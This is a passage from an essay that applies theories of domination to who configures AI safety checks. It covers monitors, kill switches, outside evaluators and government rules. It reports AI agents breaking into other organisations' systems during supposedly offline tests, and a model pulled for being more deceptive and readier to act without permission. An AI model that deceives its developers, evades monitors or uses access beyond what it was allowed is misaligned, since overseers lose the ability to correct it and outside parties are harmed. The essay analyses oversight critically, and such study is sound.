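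Whether power over the set-up is domination also depends largely on who writes the law. Maas worries that many of the technical standards under the European Union's AI Act will be written by industry employees, who aren't required to have a background in law even though the work involves interpreting human rights. A company that helps to write its own constraints is much like a director who can rewrite the rules of the tribunal.

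### When nobody seems to hold the power

Suppose a consultant sets up the agency's checks, hands over the passwords and moves abroad. She had power over claimants while she could choose the settings, but she has none now, even though the agency might rehire her. The charge of domination therefore no longer applies to her, though it still stands for the period before she left. It now applies to the director, who can change her design. If she kept a hidden way into the system, she still has power over claimants. If she locked the settings so that nobody can ever change them, claimants live with the results of her past power, but no present agent dominates them through those settings.

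Ignorance is also a complete defence while it lasts, because domination requires awareness of the power. A vendor's engineer dominates nobody by leaving a default unchanged without knowing that it cuts off families with missing records. But Pettit grants Kolodny's point that people are likely to discover such powers sooner or later, and the engineer could learn of this one from a single audit report. The awareness does not have to be detailed. The director needs to know only that a memo can remove households' protection, not which households it will harm. A director who refuses to open the audit report for fear of its contents already knows that a memo can do this.

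The hardest case is when several firms each set part of the arrangement. Suppose one defines hardship, another supplies the records and a third chooses the default for missing data, and nobody can overrule them. Lovett and Pettit distinguish ways a collection of people can do what none of them could do alone. Shoppers are a mere multitude because they move prices without any joint purpose. A corporation is an agent because its procedures give it judgements and purposes of its own. Between these are teams, such as the people in a consumer boycott, who act together for a limited purpose.

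If the firms form a consortium that votes on the settings, the consortium is the configurer. Even without a formal body, the firms could dominate claimants as a group. Pettit gives the example of a newcomer to a café full of hostile racists, who dominate the newcomer as a group if each knows that the others would support an attempt to throw the newcomer out. The firms would be in a similar position if each knew that the others would go along with any loosening of the checks that pleased the agency. But if each firm simply sells its product, the arrangement has no configurer, just as the unplanned mixture of controllers in an office building has none.

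Maas argues that although many people are involved and no single developer matters much, all the developers and deployers together exercise power. This does not establish domination, since shoppers together exercise power over prices and dominate nobody. One could also defend the charge of domination by accepting that domination can exist without a dominator. Icardi defends the political theorist Dorothea Gädeke's idea of systemic domination, according to which a woman in a sexist society lacks power even if she has no dealings with any man. Kolodny (2025) replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that it is hard to make sense of domination unless some person, group or thing does the dominating.

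Kolodny seems right about that, so the objection to AI checks fails where the firms are a mere multitude. But claimants still have a complaint. In Pettit's view, a complaint of injustice can be directed at a bystander who is able to put things right, not only at an offender. Here the bystander might be the legislature that allowed the agency to run on settings nobody is answerable for.

### Kolodny's alternative

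Kolodny has his own account of what is wrong with being in someone's power. Wilson (2024), reviewing Kolodny's 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, describes it as the view that people have a claim against being subordinate to others in a social hierarchy. A hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard, where regard means favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy. Many of these inequalities are harmless because of what Kolodny calls tempering factors. An inequality may be brief, easy to escape, limited in content, or offset by a relationship in which the same people are equals. For example, passengers have to obey a flight attendant, but only on the plane.

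Kolodny writes that, on this account, only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so nobody can be the inferior of a company or a ministry. If a company configures the checks, any complaint has to concern the people who make its decisions, so its internal structure matters. A founder who controls most of the votes may be the superior of everyone whom the checks affect. Power is harder to attribute to any individual when a large committee shares it under strict rules. If AI systems came to configure the checks themselves, as Brin once wondered, nobody would be subordinate to them under Kolodny's theory. Under Pettit's theory, they could still dominate people if they were agents that knew their power, which is a reason to prefer his theory for that case.

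For a state, Kolodny's solution is a chain of control. As Wilson sets it out, anyone subordinate to one body is also subordinate to any higher body that controls it. If the highest body is the people, and each citizen has equal influence over it, no official in the chain is a citizen's superior. The people must be able to choose the highest officials, overrule them, and give them directions that they follow. Officials must also have no more discretion than their office requires. The director of the closed agency, who can rewrite any rule without notice, has far more discretion than that. A private company's chain of control usually ends with its shareholders, and most people affected by its checks are not shareholders.

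The chain may be weak even where it exists. Kolodny thinks that voters direct officials mainly by electing a party with a clear platform, and Wilson asks whether citizens are then subordinate between elections. This doubt is stronger for the settings of AI checks, since few parties will campaign on the number of objections needed to hold up a payment. Pettit adds that Kolodny's standard of equal influence is easy to meet, because it requires only that each vote would have the same chance of deciding the result if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. Claimants who made up 3% of the voters would have equal influence in this sense even if they lost every time.

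On Pettit's reading, Kolodny's theory is also more lenient toward well-meaning configurers. Subordination requires the stronger party to use or endorse the power, or the weaker party to submit to it. Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, would no longer subordinate his wife Nora if he came to regret the power that law and custom gave him and never used it, although he would still dominate her. Similarly, a director who left the settings alone and wished that the legislature would take them over might not subordinate anyone. The same might be true of a director whose claimants had never heard of the power and had no occasion to defer to it. Pettit objects that this makes subordination depend too much on the attitudes of the people involved, so much that the weak may share the blame for their own subordination.

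But Kolodny's theory gives stronger grounds than Pettit's for objecting to a configurer who never interferes with anyone directly. When a critic asked about the material and symbolic frameworks within which people live, Kolodny answered that people who have more opportunity than others to influence those frameworks already have unequal power over others. This comes close to meta-power, and it would apply to the labour department without our having to show that leaving age out of an audit interferes with older applicants. Kolodny also thinks people can have a complaint when everyone is equally powerless over a framework that gives some people more power than others. Claimants facing many separate vendors could therefore have a complaint of inferiority even though nobody dominates them through the arrangement as a whole. If the vendors have more say over the settings, the natural remedy in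 Kolodny's view is to give claimants an equal say. If nobody has any say, the remedy is to change the settings so that they no longer give some people power over the rest.

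## Who sets up AI checks today

In the benefits agency example, claimants have no say over the director's rules by assumption. Step 4 of the objection is that real people subject to an arrangement of checks also do not control the configurer's choice. This factual claim can be tested against the arrangements that companies and governments made in 2025 and 2026.

Most of these arrangements guard against models that deceive their developers or break into other people's computers, so almost anyone such a model could harm depends on them. Few consist only of AI systems checking one another. More often, a model flags a problem and a person decides what to do about it, or people do the checking themselves with AI tools.

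### Models that watch models

OpenAI has the fullest example of AI checking AI. It rebuilt its controls after its test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life (research, use by staff, and release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the containment to test it. A separate model monitors each frontier model in training and, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, can order a halt itself.

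A central service called Control Room carries out orders to halt research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job needs Control Room's permission to get output from a model, and that the output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Any job that uses a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

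People still make many of the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff have thirty minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, and the process stops if they can't. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests for output. Under these defaults, uncertainty holds up OpenAI's research, whereas the benefits agency's default for missing data disadvantages the claimant.

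OpenAI's monitors have a mandate, information and the means to act, but only against models and research jobs. OpenAI wrote the mandate, trains the monitors and can change both. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review OpenAI's decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That spreads power more widely than the agency director's memo does, but the board answers to no electorate. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has given no figures on how often the system has halted a job or how many alarms were false. Without those figures, outsiders would struggle to judge the system.

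OpenAI has accepted some setbacks under its own rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission. The cancellation counts in OpenAI's favour, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a normal business decision about a model users would not have liked. It also did not give anyone outside the company a say in the next decision.

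In July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth case.

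Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is more reassuring than the first search, but Claude was judging Claude's behavior and may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also contains a section on Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Anthropic supplied the argument under review, the reviewer and the reviewer's instructions.

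Rival companies have also checked each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. People designed the tests, and AI models helped run and grade them. In one respect this was closer to Madison's plan than the internal monitors are, because neither company depended on the other for income. But both took part by choice, either could decline to do it again, and neither could make the other change anything.

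### Outside evaluators and their terms

Outside human evaluators have seen more. Anthropic's dealings with METR are especially useful evidence because the two worked together under several sets of terms in the autumn of 2026.

METR's October review concerned Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker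 than the public evidence suggested.

That is direct evidence for step 4. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding each example, such as keeping useful details from attackers. But people who read only the public version could not have objected to a weakness they could not see. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, so the public learned of the weakness because Anthropic allowed METR to publish. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

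Evaluators have since won better terms, though some have gained more than others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access Anthropic is developing.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Anthropic's power over what they publish |
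|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | The internal risk report | May veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November review | The internal risk report and much other internal data | May redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did so |
| First tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Must approve publication |
| Second tier | More information | May require redactions, which evaluators may dispute in public |
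| Third tier (six METR staff) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | May require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |

Anthropic chose the evaluators in every row. It can also decide each evaluator's tier, much as the agency's director decides which files a checker reads.

The November review shows the benefits and limits of greater access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In a companion report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development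 amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. The worry is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether it justified every redaction.

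The evaluators got these terms by bargaining in private, and the public had no part in the talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The evaluators had some leverage, because a company needs reviewers who are free to criticise it if it wants the public to believe their favourable reviews.

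Money is another source of influence, and *The Federalist* warned against letting one branch of government control another's pay. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

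*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to the people they evaluate, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay appeared a month before the new terms, which weaken its argument. METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, and Anthropic would attract attention if it threw METR out, though it still could. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners.

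Anthropic also controls the standard that the evaluators apply. Part of their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, but it can rewrite those commitments at any time, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment it is about to break, an evaluator may correctly find that the company has kept all its commitments. The policy does give the board, a separate trust and senior executives a chance to block major advances in capability.

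### What governments have added

Government checks on developers vary widely in force, and the most prominent American one is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team test the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

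According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company therefore picks its own checker. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, which may later become law, so the companies may end up writing the rules that a future regulator applies to them.

Stanger's essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), describes a federal executive order of 2 June under which companies may give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain new models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process. Officials sent the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies and do not intend to publish it. A secret framework fails even the procedural test for a checked power, since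 most of the people concerned cannot know its rules, though tests for dangerous capabilities may need some secrecy.

In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The president chose its leader and can presumably change its mandate as easily as he created the task force.

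The Federal Trade Commission is a stronger constraint because it acts under published law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, and the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies did not choose the commission and cannot dismiss it, though they can contest its demands in court. Its mandate covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it can investigate whether a company misled customers about its safeguards, but it has no general authority to decide how AI systems should check one another.

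The European Union's AI Act, a public law that an elected parliament helped to pass, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine the developer, which may appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Businesses that build on a model may complain to the Commission's AI Office.

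Even so, companies write much of the detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company will meet its duties under the Act. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the newer framework at least once a year, and executives such as its head of safety systems and general counsel can propose changes. The Act leaves some settings to whoever configures the checks, as did the statute that limited how many objections the benefits agency could require.

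In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, Australians could not contest it through their own government, because a government cannot act on what it does not know. Better American regulation might have prevented the breach, but it would not have given Australians any control, since they do not vote in American elections.

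State control therefore replaces private domination with public domination, and how much this helps depends on the state's procedures. Europeans can read the AI Act, elect the parliament that may amend it and challenge decisions in court. Americans can do none of this with a classified testing process, and can only change the government that runs it. Step 4 is almost entirely true of the companies' internal checks and of the secret American framework. It is only partly true of the European rules, because they give the public real but indirect control over any particular setting.

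American voters also have some power. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing that gave Democrats large majorities in the November 2026 elections. But the president opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. A law may therefore take years despite this public support, while a company can change its monitoring rules whenever it chooses.

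### Proposals to change who decides

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes to turn much of the current voluntary practice into law. His five-part plan consists of risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a link between a model's abilities and the safeguards it needs. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or state-licensed evaluators would do the testing, and the government could block a model's training or use if its abilities outran its safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

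This would remedy the main weakness in METR's position. A company could no longer end an evaluator's authority after an unwelcome report, and a finding could have consequences the company did not choose. The legislature that set the thresholds and the body that issued the licences would have the power to configure the checks, instead of the company. People would then need control over those institutions, and a licensing body can depend on industry as much as a paid evaluator does.

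Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry controlling the rules meant to restrain it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes a hostile version of the charge and predicts that the evaluators would be Anthropic's own associates. After Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

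Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. The company shared an earlier draft bill with Congress, which later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic, argued that the draft would also have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better. Under the November plan, federal rules are a minimum that states may exceed, and companies that comply can still face lawsuits. Public criticism may have contributed to that change, though no one outside Anthropic could have required it.

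The danger of capture is a reason to look closely at who would license evaluators and write the thresholds, but a poor reason to prefer the present arrangement, in which Anthropic chooses its evaluators without needing anyone's licence. Not all of Amodei's critics want lighter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Their bill would take the decision to build such systems away from the companies, rather than decide who should check them.

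Industry leaders have also proposed supervising themselves jointly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American securities firms fund to regulate themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could stop one company from weakening its own checks to gain an advantage. It would also replace several separate configurers with one, and the public would have a vote in it only if its founders allowed it.

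Stanger thinks such bodies have a design flaw. Her evidence is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions, with funding that eventually exceeded $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. The board could still rule on cases, but Zuckerberg controlled the rules and what the board could review, like the agency director who can rewrite the tribunal's rules.

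Stanger instead proposes building AI services outside the companies, with libraries, unions, tribal nations and other civic institutions in charge. Each institution would run small AI systems for its own community, with limited computing power and a fixed term. A county historical society might have a system trained on its archive, whose term would end after three years unless the society's board renewed it. Users could take their data to another provider. She estimates that a founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a full national system $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

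This would give people a local board they can reach and an easy way to leave, which they lack in most current arrangements. That could reduce domination a good deal for everyday uses, such as searching records or getting advice. It would do less about the most capable models, because someone who moved to a library's AI would still be exposed to a break-in by an agent from a frontier company. Stanger would make users prove their identity and location before they could use the most dangerous capabilities, but she does not specify who would decide which capabilities those are.

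## Who guards the last guardian

Each of these proposals leaves somebody with final authority, such as the body that would license evaluators under Amodei's plan. In the open version of the benefits agency, that is the tribunal, which can stop the director from rewriting the checks. But the tribunal might be lazy, biased or corrupt, and so might a court set above it. If every guard needs another guard, putting a check on the configurer may only shift domination to whoever runs that check.

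The tribunal doesn't inherit all of the director's power, because it can block a memo but can't write one. A harsher rule now needs both the director and the tribunal, rather than the director alone. That makes claimants safer, but the tribunal can still let a harsher rule through if it knows the director wants one.

### Why rules do not enforce themselves

The problem takes its name from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Pettit finds Dante, Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant using it to argue against giving a separate body control over a sovereign. Hurwicz stated the problem more precisely in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007).

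Hurwicz describes an institution's rules as a list of permitted moves, which he calls legal strategies, and the outcome of every combination of them. People also have illegal strategies, such as lying and bribery. The game they actually play, which he calls the true game, includes both kinds.

Hurwicz disagrees with some economists who regard Nash equilibria as self-enforcing. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, but these economists compare only legal strategies. Suppose the agency's rules let a vendor choose between a thorough review, which earns it $3 million after costs, and a quick one, which earns it $2 million. The thorough review is the vendor's best legal choice, but faking one would earn it $3.5 million, or nothing if the agency found out. Faking earns more on average if the agency would catch it less than one time in seven. Somebody therefore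 has to look for fakes, and that person can take a bribe.

AI overseers face a mathematical version of this regress. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that whether a highly general AI system will keep supervising another correctly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The same problem applies to a second supervisor that watches the first, so no finite chain of supervisors gives a certified guarantee about the system at the bottom. Several fallible supervisors may still make failure much less likely, as three independent checkers did in the earlier calculations.

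Making misbehavior less likely does not end domination, though, because a guard at the top who almost never misbehaves may still be able to do so at will. Even if the agency could prove that all three AI checkers would follow their instructions perfectly, domination would remain because the director would still write those instructions.

### Spikes, honest judges and elections

Hurwicz thought Juvenal too gloomy, since people do enforce many rules tolerably well. He describes several ways to stop the regress.

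One answer is a physical device that needs no guard. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and nobody can bribe them. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) applies similar reasoning to monitoring inside an AI system. A monitor that has to work out whether the system's processing has failed relies on that same processing, and a second monitor to check the first would need a third. The paper concludes that the signal to halt must be a direct interrupt, built into the system, that does not depend on any judgement. OpenAI's Control Room is somewhat similar, since it blocks all requests when it breaks down.

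The agency could use a similar device, such as payment software that cannot stop anyone's money until ten days after it sends a notice. This would restrain the proposing system and the caseworkers without another layer of supervision, but it would not restrain a director who could order new software.

Hurwicz's next solution relies on "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power, money, charisma or standing to discourage it in the guards below them. He thinks such people exist, especially among judges, though they are perhaps rare. A tribunal of intervenors would enforce the benefits statute faithfully. But if only their consciences made them do so, claimants would depend on their goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kind master. Intervenors can therefore solve the problem of enforcement without reducing domination.

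Elections depend less on virtue. Suppose the officials who enforce a law and their elected supervisors are all corrupt. Voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the next ones a selfish reason to keep the officials honest. Ambition can also check corruption without an election. In another of Hurwicz's examples, an agency's staff took bribes and gave their superiors a share, until senior judicial officials ran a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

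Both examples depend on somebody finding out. The voters have to learn about the corruption, and the judicial officials had to suspect it. The closed agency's director could weaken the checks without breaking any rule, so an ambitious prosecutor might have no crime to expose.

### A circle of guards

The regress would also stop if the guards watched one another in a circle. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He says this works if watching someone makes them truthful, which is a demanding condition.

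Suppose three vendors each supply one of the agency's checkers and also review one another's work in a circle. A vendor saves $1 million by skimping on its reviews. If the vendor reviewing it is careful, the skimping vendor has an 80% chance of being caught and losing a $3 million contract, for an expected loss of $2.4 million. If its reviewer also skimps, it won't be caught.

Whether all three vendors are careful or all three skimp, none gains by switching alone. Each does best to copy the vendor that watches it, so one careless vendor can lead the other two to skimp. Likewise, one vendor that is careful whatever the others do can restore care throughout the circle, because the vendor it watches then has a reason to be careful, and so does the next. This circle therefore needs only one intervenor, and a model as reliable as Claude Opus 5.5 was in Vaid's experiments might be enough.

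But the circle works only if the penalty is large enough, and the director sets the penalty. If a vendor caught skimping loses less than $1.25 million, skimping is profitable even under a careful watcher, and the honest vendor no longer influences the others. The director could also rearrange the circle so that the honest vendor watches nobody. The three vendors need no further guard as long as the director doesn't change the circle, but none of them watches the director.

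A circle of checks can protect claimants from the director only if it includes everyone who can still change it. Republican Rome was a partial example. Only magistrates could propose laws, but citizens' assemblies had to pass them, and those assemblies also elected the magistrates. Machiavelli admired Rome and made the common people the "guardians of liberty". Vergara points out in *Republican Constitutionalism* that Machiavelli gave them legislative, military and constituent power for this task, the last being the authority to found or remake a constitution. Hurwicz also describes a circle, in which officials protect citizens from dangerous people, supervisors watch the officials, and the citizens, as voters, watch the supervisors.

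### Three masters and a slave

If the people are the final guard, they may be too powerful themselves. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that citizens with enough power to restrain the state also have enough to dominate any individual among them. Republican freedom would then be impossible, since everyone would be at the mercy of either the state or the people.

Simpson's argument starts with three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In the case he calls Nearly Coordinated Masters, one master is ready to attack and the other two are kind and refuse to join in. The slave is clearly dominated, because the attack could go ahead if either kind master changed his mind. In Non-Coordinating Masters, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because it still makes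 sense for him to flatter the masters and only their own decency restrains them, which republicans refuse to count as protection.

Simpson argues that people can have joint power before they join forces. When holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, they can save him by linking arms in a chain. They have this power before anyone has moved, although none of them has it alone. The people's power to resist a government is of the same kind, because no single citizen can make a revolution and in normal times the citizens have not organised one. A republican might object that three masters who have not joined forces have no joint power over a slave yet, but this reasoning would also deny the people's power over the state. If unorganised citizens do have power over the state, then three unorganised masters have power over the slave, and any sufficiently large crowd has power over you.

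Simpson also considers whether something without a will could protect people. He thinks social norms can't, because people have to enforce them with more than disapproval. He allows that machines might one day, but the closed agency's checkers would not qualify, because the director can rewrite their settings.

He concludes that freedom must rest partly on other people's civic virtue, and that republicans should stop insisting on outside control of every power. On that view, the closed agency's claimants could be free under a sufficiently virtuous director. The objection to AI checks would then be about a configurer's character as well as its power.

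### What a crowd is able to do

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might join forces do not always have the power they would have if they did. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could attack her together but not alone. Even if two of them would like to, they can't do it until each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows, and both have a time and place in mind. Asking around would be dangerous, because in a healthy society most neighbours would be appalled. The jogger therefore does not need to win the favour of every pair of neighbours.

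Citizens can meet the same conditions when the target is an abusive government. They expect others to support a protest, civic groups know how to organise one, and memories of past successes provide a model. Lovett and Pettit add that the norms that make people ready to protest would also turn them against anyone who tried to raise a mob against an individual. In some countries, though, the conditions are not met. Citizens who fear reprisals or have lost interest in politics cannot restrain the government, however many of them there are.

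Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to make a similar reply. On their account, a group is able to block someone's choice only if its members would block it whenever they all cared enough. In their game, two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both take part. Suppose each of the two loses 1 point by taking part and gains 5 if they succeed.

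| Payoffs (first person, second person) | Second takes part | Second stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First takes part | 4, 4 | −1, 0 |
| First stays out | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

It is an equilibrium for both to take part, and also for both to stay out. If each is sure that the other will stay out, each stays out too, even if success is worth 5,000 instead of 5. In that second equilibrium they have no ability to interfere, however hostile they become. A failure to coordinate can therefore protect an individual from a crowd, as well as a ruler from his subordinates. The companies that supplied the agency's checkers kept quiet about the director for much the same reason.

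Simpson illustrated his second case with a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a well shared with higher castes in a village where everyone has come to reject caste. Ingham and Lovett answer that the example leaves out what the villagers believe about one another. If they all believe that everyone rejects caste, the Dalit is not dominated, because even if each villager secretly changed his mind, none would act without expecting support. If they instead take it for granted that people will join in enforcing caste, he is dominated, even on a day when no one at the well would actually join in.

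The same paper gives a test for when an ability to interfere is harmless. The power can be ignored if nobody would act differently once everyone knew, and knew that everyone else knew, that its holder would never use it. A husband who could legally forbid his wife to take a job fails the test even if she is certain that he never would, because employers who are less certain don't bother to recruit her. The agency's director might fail it in the same way, because landlords who don't know what the next memo will contain may refuse to rent to people on housing benefit, including those whose payments never stop.

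These replies work well for strangers in a park or citizens spread across a country, but are less convincing for three masters who see each other every day. Lovett and Pettit concede that such masters could easily agree on a plan and that the slave may have good reason to fear them. They classify this as fear of domination that might arise, not domination that already exists. That distinction will not comfort the slave much. Simpson published a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust*, the same year. The leading AI companies resemble the masters more than the strangers, because there are only a handful of them and the six that signed the White House accord will meet regularly to agree on standards.

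### A people with ready-made plans

Pettit's 2026 paper simplifies the reply. He distinguishes collective agents that make plans from those that only follow plans they already have. A town council makes plans, since it can consider any danger to the public and decide what to do. A team of lifeguards only follows them. It has one plan for a swimmer carried out to sea and another for a swimmer with cramp, and it acts when it sees either happen.

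In Pettit's view, the people are a team of the second kind. Electoral law gives them a plan for choosing representatives. Free speech, free association and the courts give them plans for contesting what the government does, and some constitutions give them one for challenging the constitution itself. Citizens play their parts because they expect others to do the same. They have no plan for combining against a particular citizen, so the people as a whole have no power to do it at will. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road act together to avoid collisions, but that does not enable them to join in attacking cyclists.

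The same comparison supports Pettit's answer to Kolodny, who thinks the people could harm someone just by ceasing to check the state. Citizens may have no joint plan to do that, just as drivers have none to abandon the rules of the road.

If enough citizens lose interest and stay at home, the check lapses without anyone planning it, leaving individuals exposed to the state. But the citizens who stayed at home did not jointly decide to harm anybody. The state then dominates the individual, because the people have failed to guard against it.

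Elections are a more serious difficulty for Pettit. They give a majority a ready-made way to act together, which it can use to elect a party that promises to make life harder for people on benefits. Ingham and Lovett acknowledge that popular control moves discretion without eliminating it. If majorities direct the officials, the majorities have the discretion. Pettit could answer that constitutional rules against discrimination limit what an elected government may do to a minority, and that the minority shares in control of the government. How well this protects claimants depends on the rules. He therefore answers the fear that the people could pick on any individual at random better than the fear that a majority could mistreat an unpopular group.

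### Numbers without a procedure

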